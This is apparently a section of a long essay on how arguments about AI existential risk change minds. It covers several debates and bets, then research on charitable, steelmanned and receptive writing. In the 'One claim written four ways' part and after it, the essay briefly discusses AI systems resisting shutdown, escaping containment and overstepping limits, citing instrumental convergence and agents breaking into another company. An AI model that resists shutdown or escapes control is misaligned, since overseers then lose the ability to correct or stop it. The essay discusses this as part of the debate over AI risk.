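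Better data does not always settle a dispute. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested whether conservatives, people at both political extremes or neither group are worse at updating on evidence, using two studies with 6,181 participants in total. The paper's full title ends with "The Answer Depends on the Question." This kind of result doesn't make any of the rival camps give up, but it may be progress, because they can now argue about which question matters.

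Tests that every side accepts can also leave the main disagreement untested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes this problem. One theory may make a clear prediction about an experiment, while its rivals yield only low-confidence predictions that depend on extra assumptions. If researchers insist on an experiment for which every theory has a prediction, they may test something peripheral.

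The AI project had a similar difficulty. Anyone can check whether the American economy grew by 4% a year, but the answer would not have shifted the median person's view on either side. The concerned care enormously about whether someone has solved alignment, but experts they chose would judge that, and the skeptics had no particular reason to trust those experts. The dangerous-capabilities question did better because it concerned what a system can do and outside testers would judge the answer.

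The institute has suggested that future collaborations use a smaller group of people who work well together, and give them more time and research support. Including questions that resolve within months would also help. Participants could then see whether they update as they said they would, and whether the two sides interpret the same event differently.

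## Long written exchanges and what they changed

The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration argued for eight weeks. Some people in the AI-risk communities have argued in public for years, and a few have later explained what happened to their views. An exchange like this can change someone's credence. Even if it persuades nobody, it may be worth having if it helps both sides identify the narrower question that divides them, or if it produces a testable forecast, with the two sides committing to different probabilities before anyone knows the answer.

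### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated Hanson, an economist who argues that most disagreements are dishonest, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would outpace the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". MIRI later collected the posts and the transcript of a later live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013), which is about 730 pages long.

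Yudkowsky argued that an AI good at designing AI would build a better one, which would be better still at design, and that this feedback could take a system from unimportant to unstoppable within weeks or even hours. He also pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain gave humans enormous power over other apes.

Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single village or firm took over the world, because others copied the new methods or traded for them. He expected AI to advance through many small improvements by many groups, which would keep any one project's lead modest.

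Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave up his main claim in their collected debate, as the titles of their closing posts suggest. Hanson's is "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's is "What I Think, If Not Why". They did make some progress in identifying what they disagreed about. Near the end, Hanson suggested that it came down to two questions much narrower than whether AI will take over the world: how much an AI's basic architecture matters compared with the knowledge stored in it, and how quickly researchers could find a long series of architectural insights.

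Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Hanson reported that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. As with the Munk vote, these totals don't show whether anyone switched sides. In 2014, Hanson returned to the subject in a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom".

The debate has been hard to score, partly because few of its claims came with dates or probabilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attempts it anyway, starting with easier cases such as Cyc, a project to build AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. Yudkowsky was right to think Cyc unpromising. One commenter on the scoring thought most of the questions should wait, since the intelligence explosion has not happened yet. Another thought computing power had turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied.

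Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalized much earlier and faster than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He revised his view of how AI develops, but the reason he gave was the progress of the 2010s, not anything Hanson wrote. The scorer also found that people misremember the two men's positions, so someone who says the debate vindicated one side may be defending a position that neither man took.

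### Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations and the Olympiad bet

In 2021, Yudkowsky had several long written conversations with other researchers, which MIRI published. One was with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, about whether an AI could be capable enough to help make the world safe without being dangerous itself. Yudkowsky thought that finding plans that work in the real world requires a general ability to steer toward outcomes, and that this ability is dangerous whatever the plan is for. Ngo thought AI might become very good at science, or at proposing plans, before it pursued large goals of its own.

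Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their conversation on method. Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought a deep enough theory could rule things out without a list of short-term forecasts, much as physics rules out perpetual motion machines. Discussing method made their disagreement clearer but probably no easier to resolve, because they differed on what should count as evidence.

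Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated whether AI's impact would arrive gradually. Christiano argued that before any AI transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes. They had trouble finding something to bet on because their predictions for the next few years were often similar. They did differ on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

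Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He had first put the chance of an AI that could win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. After looking at real problems and medal thresholds, he raised this to 8% for gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, put the chance of gold above 16%.

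They had also been a little careless about dates. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that both men had at some point said "end of 2025", while the 8% was for an AI built before the contest itself. The difference hardly mattered, because in July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported a gold-level result within days. OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so it didn't achieve the result to which Christiano had given a 4% chance.

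Christiano had said that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won. A bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2, which is what the forecasts imply if Yudkowsky's was exactly 16%:

gold: 16% / 8% = 2 in favor of Yudkowsky

no gold: 92% / 84% = 1.1 in favor of Christiano

Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI progress should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 67%. That shift is small for a correct forecast made more than three years ahead because both men had thought gold unlikely. If Yudkowsky had said 60%, the result would have favored him by 7.5 to 1, and a failure to win gold would have favored Christiano by 2.3 to 1.

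Christiano also wrote down how the result should affect his other beliefs. He thought an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds. He made this plan before he knew the result, and the forecast doesn't show whether he followed it. Others were surprised too, since the experts in the 2022 tournament had thought gold about as unlikely as he did.

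The result is less informative about the original dispute. AI reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2024 and gold a year later, which was faster than Christiano expected but looks fairly gradual. People had also disagreed beforehand about what a gold medal would mean. In the discussion of a separate wager, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter expected some problems to be so similar to earlier ones that solving them would not take much creativity. A skeptic who believed that could lose the bet without changing her estimate of the danger from AI.

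### Karnofsky's critique and what changed his mind

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute, which later became MIRI. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess it.

The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that are good for humanity. Karnofsky thought the chance of this ending in disaster was more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions, and that its theory would probably be irrelevant.

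His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky described such software in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve some objective.
2. Show the user the result.

An agent differs from a tool only in the second step, where it carries out the action itself. He thought advanced AI would be a tool by default, since almost all existing software was, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. If so, the institute was preparing for the more dangerous kind of AI and ignoring the safer one.

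Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, had already seen a draft of Karnofsky's complaints and agreed that they were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. Yudkowsky answered the tool argument that June in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, and Muehlhauser followed in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Karnofsky called their replies highly thoughtful, but he still believed the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development. He now thought most of their other disagreements were about how broad the institute's mission should be and how high a standard it should meet.

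When Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser recorded a *Conversation on existential risk* in January 2014, they still did not understand each other very well. Yudkowsky began by saying that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions came from a conference. Muehlhauser said that his last guess about them had been wrong.

By 2016, Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy and considered AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. He announced this change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and explained it at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012, he had assumed that any important topic has a community of experts, and that if these experts did not endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage. His best guess was that these counterarguments involved tools and agents.

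That explanation began to look wrong after Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, without having definite reasons to dismiss them. Karnofsky had skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before it came out and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own tool argument. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

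He also learned more about machine learning, and two things he learned counted directly against the tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it harder to see how a system reached its answers.

Karnofsky says his changes of mind seemed "driven primarily by new observations." This is probably fair, but many of the observations were about arguments. He learned that critics of *Superintelligence* had weaker objections than he expected, which he could learn only by reading and judging those objections. The institute's replies didn't persuade him in 2012, yet he came to accept much of the same case once he had seen how other people responded to it.

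His account is also a recollection, and people do not always know why they changed their minds. He had moved to a new city and shared a house with someone who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He acknowledges that his changing social circle played a part, though he thinks a minor one. Neither the 2012 critique nor the 2016 account gives a probability of AI catastrophe, so readers cannot tell how much his view changed.

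Still, he predicted what would change his mind better than many participants in the adversarial collaboration did. In his 2012 critique, he wrote that more impressive endorsements might change it. Three years later, endorsements of very similar arguments had done much to change it, although they were more for Bostrom's book than for the institute. Writing down his reasons in 2012 probably also made it easier to notice when one of them failed.

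### A contest to change a foundation's views

In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its own views. Entrants could argue about the probability of AGI by 2043, or of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) published the judges' estimates beforehand, and they varied widely, from roughly 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second.

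Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and six winners. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of an essay's score, and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. Under the rules, an essay could also be useful by identifying a crux, even if nobody's probability estimate changed. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI within 30 years and one arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

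Readers asked whether the winning essays had made Open Philanthropy less worried, and some feared that they had. Schukraft replied that he wouldn't say the essays had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the best challenges to the foundation's position came from people more skeptical than the judges. The judges had rewarded some essays for arguing clearly, even though they rejected the conclusions.

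"Not a ton" could mean a few percentage points or nothing at all. The announcement doesn't give the judges' estimates after reading the essays, although the foundation had already collected a first set and could easily have asked for a second. It also doesn't identify which arguments had the most effect.

Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essay received, for its report on the 2022 tournament. Schukraft calls the report the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The report contains arguments, but much of its interest lies in the superforecasters' low estimates. Alexander, too, found the tournament's forecasts more persuasive than its arguments.

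### Common ground in 2025

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor published "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", which includes a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

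Two months later, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a workshop in July, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the "AI 2027" camp that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They mainly disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. Kapoor and Narayanan think building it would require a slow process of learning from the real world, while the "AI 2027" camp expects rapid progress once AI automates AI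 research.

This is much better than arguing about whether AI is "normal", but it also shows why the next few years may not settle much. Both sides think AI could outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. High scores and embarrassing failures will therefore both be weak evidence about who is right. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty when they looked for bets. Some of the agreement also means little, since one person may call something "possible" at a probability of 10% and another at 90%.

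Nobody in the statement reports changing their credence because of the other side's arguments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to events since April and improvements in the forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

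The statement contains few forecasts that could distinguish the two views, but both camps said they were working together on measurements that would. If they agree on the measurements before the results come in, these will probably be more useful than the eleven points of agreement.

### Readers who leave no record

All these exchanges are well known because the people involved were prominent or because something notable came of them. If Karnofsky had kept his 2012 view, he would have had little reason to publish a long account of it four years later. A private conversation would not appear in a list like this even if it changed someone's mind completely. These cases can show how a person might change her mind, but not how often long arguments have that effect.

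They also provide very little evidence about readers, who far outnumber the writers. One exception is a blogger at Econlib, who read the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually. He was surprised that Hanson thought superintelligence plausible at all. But he doesn't say whether the debate changed his view, and someone who writes a post about a 730-page book is unlikely to be a typical reader.

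During debate weeks on the Effective Altruism Forum, users mark how much they agree or disagree with a statement on a scale, and can change their position as they read. A count of users who moved would include people who never write posts, but it would miss anyone who read everything first and voted once at the end. The debates have also covered somewhat different topics, such as whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority, so even a large shift would not show what users thought about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

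## Charitable writing and whether it persuades

Writers in the AI-risk communities often urge one another to be charitable. This can mean describing an opponent's view accurately, strengthening it or being polite about it, and these aims can conflict. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, who argued in 2012 about whether advanced AI would be a tool, have both since objected to steelmanning, a popular form of charity. Most of the evidence on whether charity persuades anyone comes from subjects other than AI risk.

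### Four practices

The principle of charity comes from the philosophy of language. Neil Wilson named it in 1959, and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made it part of their accounts of how we understand one another. The principle is that a listener should interpret a speaker's words so that most of what she says comes out true and reasonable. If a friend says that everyone has left town for the summer, you take her to mean that most people have.

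Steelmanning means answering the strongest argument you can construct for your opponent's conclusion, whether or not she holds that argument herself. It differs from the principle of charity, which concerns what she means.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test after another economist, Paul Krugman, claimed that liberals can imitate conservatives but not the reverse. Caplan (2011) borrowed the idea from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for human. In the procedure quoted by Noahpinion (2014), Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Readers would catch a perfect imitator about one time in six, as often as if they guessed at random.

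The law professor Ilya Somin tried an informal version of the ideological Turing test by writing liberal arguments on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he explains that his readers already knew he was a libertarian and that he had used little aggressive rhetoric. Someone who understands the ideas can therefore still fail the test by getting the tone wrong.

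The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a set of rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian (2014) reprints them from one of Dennett's books. In short, a critic should:

1. Restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent wishes she had put it that way herself.
2. List the points on which they agree, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything she has learned from the opponent.
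4. Only then begin to criticize.

Rapoport's rules make the opponent the judge of whether the restatement is fair. They also add some courtesy, which the Turing test doesn't require.

### One claim written four ways

Suppose Bob, a skeptic, says that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Alice is worried about AI and wants to respond, so she first has to describe his view. As a hostile critic, she might write:

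> Bob thinks a machine smarter than any human will sit quietly while someone walks across the room and unplugs it. Apparently nobody has told him that software can be copied.

As a charitable reader:

> Bob means that people own the hardware AI runs on, so if a system starts doing serious damage, they can stop it before the damage becomes a catastrophe. He surely doesn't mean that an off switch could never fail.

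As a steelmanner:

> Developers can make shutdown reliable enough that the risk of a system escaping is acceptably small. They can monitor the hardware, restrict internet access and give several people independent ways to cut the power. A system could then escape only if all of these safeguards failed at once.

To pass the ideological Turing test:

> AI is software, and software doesn't care whether it is running. People fear death because they evolved to, and nothing similar happened to a language model. Programs misbehave every day, and we stop them, fix the bug and start them again. We can do the same with a more capable program.

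The charitable version makes Bob's sentence sensible but doesn't explain why he is so confident. The steelman gives a reason, but probably not Bob's, because he may think these precautions waste money if the system will never resist. Only the Turing-test version explains his confidence. It probably also fits many real skeptics, since respondents in Field's survey who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think we can always turn them off.

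Each version calls for a different reply:

| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Hostile | Any way for software to outlast one machine |
| Charitable | Reasons to think owners would notice too late |
| Steelman | Signs that developers skip these precautions, or that the precautions fail together |
| Turing test | Systems that resist shutdown without anything like a fear of death |

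The steelman assumes careful containment, and Alice has a good argument against it because OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Bob could accept that and still think that software doesn't care whether it is running. To persuade him, Alice needs the argument from instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive in Gates's interviews was told to maximize profit, and that alone gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it fears nothing.

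### The case for charity

In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Dennett warns that hunting for contradictions in an opponent's work encourages uncharitable readings, which give the critic an easy target that usually has little to do with the real issue. Alice's hostile version has this problem. She could win the argument about copying software without giving Bob a reason to change his mind. Finding the real disagreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will resolve it, though. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration learned to summarize each other's views and still did not converge.

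Rapoport thought that charity also makes an opponent easier to persuade, because the opponent feels understood. It can help onlookers too. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) finds a restatement that meets Rapoport's standard very helpful when he wants a quick first impression of an unfamiliar debate, as many readers of arguments about AI risk do. But he observes that critics almost never restate the other side's position this well, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort.

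In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander makes the more ambitious claim that careful argument is an asymmetric weapon. He argues that it works better for people who are right, because true claims have better evidence behind them. He calls violence and emotional appeals symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are wrong. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander says argument has this advantage under ideal conditions, when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allows that those conditions may never occur. At a minimum, he wants two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience cheering them on.

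His evidence is mostly anecdotal. After he wrote a post against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters commented that it was a good case, and one said it had shifted some of his views but not his overall choice. A better example comes from Porter and Wood, who failed to find Nyhan and Reifler's backfire effect. The four then designed a larger study together and found that fact-checking generally doesn't backfire.

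Alexander admits that careful argument is slow and reaches few people, but he expects its small advantage to add up. If careful argument gives each person a 55% chance of reaching the right answer, and 101 people decide independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it will almost always be right. But if each person's chance is only 45%, the majority of 101 will be right just 16% of the time, and larger groups will do worse. The benefit also shrinks if everyone has read the same few essays.

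Nobody can check whether debate about AI risk moves people toward the truth more often than away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, so detailed argument does not reliably favor the truth when listeners can't check it. Discussion may also favor people who can explain their reasons more easily. An engineer with a well-founded sense that ambitious technical forecasts go wrong could lose to someone with a neat but false argument, even if both are polite.

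### The case against charity

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI says people should stop treating charity as a virtue in argument. He complains that the word covers both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about other people. The most reasonable-sounding account of what Bob believes may be wrong. Bob may really have meant "always." If Alice quietly changes this to "in time to prevent a catastrophe," she may miss the mistake that makes him so confident, and he gets no chance to correct it.

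Bensinger also thinks that accusing critics of being uncharitable can protect bad claims. If Alice points out that "always" would have to cover a system with copies on thousands of computers, Bob can call this uncharitable without saying which cases he meant.

One could reply that people do speak loosely, so a charitable interpretation is often accurate, and Alice can ask Bob if she isn't sure. Most people also interpret their opponents too harshly, and correcting for that bias makes them more accurate. Bensinger agrees and calls this correction "non-uncharitableness," so much of his objection is to the word "charity." He also concedes that vagueness about charity has a social use, because it lets people drop a false view by claiming they meant something more sensible all along.

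Yudkowsky's objection to steelmanning is more fundamental. He quotes Karnofsky, who wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views" and are unsatisfying to engage with. Yudkowsky thinks steelmanning is useful when someone has met an idea only in a garbled popular form and wants to guess what an intelligent supporter would say, but that using it on someone you respect implies she can't make her own case. He does allow Alice to tell Bob that she rejects his reason but accepts his conclusion for a different one, as long as Bob is free to refuse.

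In the shutdown example, Bob should refuse. If Alice grants that we can turn off a misbehaving AI because developers will monitor it and build several off switches, she will expect them to pay for the monitoring and the switches. Bob thinks neither is necessary, so they would still disagree about what to do next.

Steelmanning makes more sense when the question is whether people can keep control of AI than when it is what a particular opponent thinks. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, defends it as the ordinary practice. It may be especially useful in the AI dispute because people who are convinced by the first argument for AI risk they encounter are more likely to keep reading and writing about the subject. The concerned side could therefore have the better-developed arguments even if it is wrong. A concerned writer can partly correct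 for this by working out the best skeptical argument herself, but she shouldn't attribute it to a skeptic who never made it.

The other worry is that charitable writing becomes so soft that it hides the claim. "There may be scenarios in which oversight proves challenging" could come from someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%. The machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot study liked a series that hardly mentioned existential risk, so a writer who wants their approval has a reason to leave the subject out. Bensinger wants people to be both nicer and ruder, and doesn't think they should fake warmth.

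A writer can be considerate toward the reader and still state a claim exactly. Giving a number helps, because it is hard to soften by accident. For example, Alice could write that she understands why Bob expects software not to care whether it is running, but that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% anyway.

### Answering objections and only mentioning them

Persuasion researchers have compared one-sided messages, which give only the writer's case, with two-sided ones, which include opposing points. Meta-analyses by the communication researchers Mike Allen and Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages are more persuasive if the writer answers the opposing points, but not if she only mentions them. On this evidence, if Alice writes that some experts expect to be able to turn AI off, she should also explain why she disagrees with them.

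The advantage of addressing counterarguments may be modest. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026) reports an experiment on health misinformation in which some corrections acknowledged a counterargument and then refuted it. Readers endorsed these more strongly than one-sided corrections, whichever source the researchers attributed them to, but the difference was small.

The same pattern may hold for AI risk. Estimates tended to fall when AI Impacts left counterarguments unanswered and to rise at Harvard, where Soares answered them. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hint.

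Research on two-sided messages also only partly tests Rapoport's rules, because a writer can answer an objection after describing it badly, and because studies often measure the reactions of bystanders. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026) had participants judge exchanges between other people, and notes that Dennett and Rapoport were mostly concerned with the effect on the opponent. It calls for experiments on that effect, and on restatements that the speaker then refutes.

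### Wording that signals receptiveness

A charitable writer may not come across as charitable. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people who are told only to sound more receptive become polite and formal, but readers feel heard when a writer engages with their views.

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to score how willing a text sounds to engage with an opposing view. In a later version of the algorithm, expressions of agreement and acknowledgment, such as "you are right" and "I understand," have by far the largest weights, about 0.26 each. Hedges have a weight of 0.037. Negations such as "would not" lower the score (−0.071), and so do "because" and "therefore," though by a negligible amount (−0.004). A writer can therefore explain her reasons in full and still sound receptive, but she will sound less so if she repeatedly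 says that the reader is wrong.

Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, tested a short training in this style. They randomly assigned 729 American liberals and conservatives to learn it or to read about a newly discovered species of fish. Each then replied to a political statement from the other side. Another 2,328 people, on the same side as the original statement, read and answered the replies. In a replication, 1,787 people read the replies but didn't have to answer.

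In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) used a harder comparison in five experiments on COVID-19 vaccines. They taught some vaccine supporters the receptive style and told others to be as persuasive as possible. Vaccine-hesitant people then judged the messages or, in one experiment, talked with a supporter for 15 minutes.

| Outcome | Subject | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
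| Rating of the writer as trustworthy, reasonable and likeable | Politics | 3.16 instead of 2.62 on a five-point scale (0.5 standard deviations) |
| Rating of the writer's political group | Politics | 2.29 instead of 2.21 (0.09 standard deviations) |
| Receptiveness of the other person's reply | Politics | Rose by about a seventh as much as the writer's own |
| Willingness to discuss the subject | Vaccines | Up 50% if both people had the training |
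| Persuasion | Vaccines | About the same as for writers told to persuade |

(The two ratings combine the main political experiment with its replication.)

The training clearly makes people like the writer more, but it hardly improves their opinion of her side, whose average rating stayed well below the middle of the scale. A concerned writer could therefore get skeptical readers to like her without changing their view that people who worry about AI are unreasonable.

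Charitable writing also helps the writer get a hearing. In another of the political studies, government executives talked in pairs, and the partner who began less receptive usually became more so, while the other hardly changed. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that acknowledging opponents' points will make them press harder. Vaccine-hesitant people also became more interested in what a receptive counterpart thought about other topics. But willingness to talk rose by 50% only when people knew that the other person had the training too, and critics of AI companies can't count on that.

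There is much less evidence that receptive wording changes what people believe. Yeomans and colleagues reported in 2020 that readers saw receptive messages as more persuasive, but people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded, as AI Impacts' decoy argument about music suggests. The political experiment measured opinions of people, not of policies. In the vaccine experiments, receptive writers did about as well as writers who tried as hard as they could to persuade, with no measurable gain from being receptive.

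A small gain in persuasion could still have gone unnoticed, because a study large enough to show that readers like a receptive writer can easily miss a small change in their beliefs. By the formula used earlier for Field's experiment, a study needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the size of the effect on liking. It needs about 1,570 per group to detect an effect a fifth as large.

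The dialogues about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* suggest that content matters more than tone. Tone may still affect whether people keep reading, and on r/ChangeMyView, arguments that used intense language were less likely to persuade.

### Testing charity on arguments about AI risk

None of the experiments on AI risk by Kestin and Soares, Field, AI Impacts, Alexander, or Hoes and Gilardi compared a fair account of the other side with an unfair one. Advice to write charitably about AI risk therefore relies on evidence about vaccines, party politics and health misinformation, where readers may have stronger loyalties than most people do about AI.

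A direct test of whether charitable writing persuades would be fairly simple. Researchers could write four versions of the passage about shutdown in an essay on AI risk. One would ignore the skeptics, one would mock them, one would describe their view without answering it, and one would answer it in words that real skeptics had approved. Skeptical readers would each get one version at random and give their probability of catastrophe before reading, afterward and a month later. They would also guess the writer's probability. If readers of the most considerate version guess too low, that version has obscured how likely the writer thinks catastrophe is.

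Such a study would need about 630 readers per version, or about 2,500 in total, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after reading. Researchers could recruit that many skeptical members of the public online, but 2,500 skeptical AI researchers would be hard to find, since the largest of the surveys, by O'Donovan and colleagues, reached 4,260 researchers of every opinion.

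## Why the disagreement survives mutual understanding

By the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most participants could explain the other side's case. The median skeptic still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant at 20%. If the disagreement were only a misunderstanding, eight weeks of discussion should have narrowed it more.

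In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave much the same arguments for skepticism as the skeptics did: extinction would take many separate failures, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics likewise named the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the incentives that make developers less cautious as the best arguments for concern.

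The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case has one notable omission, the argument that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed this. Skeptics were more likely to mention that extreme dangers deserve caution even when they are improbable.

Summarizing an opponent's view in a survey is easier than passing an ideological Turing test, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them. Still, 7 of the 11 skeptics and 6 of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with how the other group understood them. Remaining misunderstandings probably don't explain a gap of almost 20 points.

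### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. These were the median answers:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
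| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, and the skeptics' don't.)

Much of this agreement comes from counting outcomes milder than extinction. The survey had separate questions about AI causing extinction by 2100 deliberately, by accident or through human misuse. The medians for these add up to 15.5% for the concerned and 0.06% for the skeptics, so their odds differ by a factor of about 300. For the wider set of outcomes, the factor is 6.5 before 2100 and 1.6 over the thousand years. The skeptics therefore expect plenty of trouble from AI, but the survey doesn't show that they expect the same extinction as the concerned, only a few centuries later.

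Timing still matters a great deal to the disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Yet both sides thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that by 2100 AI will outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

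The skeptics gave several reasons to expect such a long delay between the two events. Many important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines may take much longer to master physical work, which an AI would need in order to control resources. Developers may run out of useful training data. Society may decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

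The two sides disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, not only about when it will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed AGI by 2070. In the collaboration, the concerned gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%, but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. When they imagined that it had happened, 10 of the 22 became more worried about catastrophe, 8 became less worried and 4 didn't change. Some thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

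### Slow change and the fate of other species

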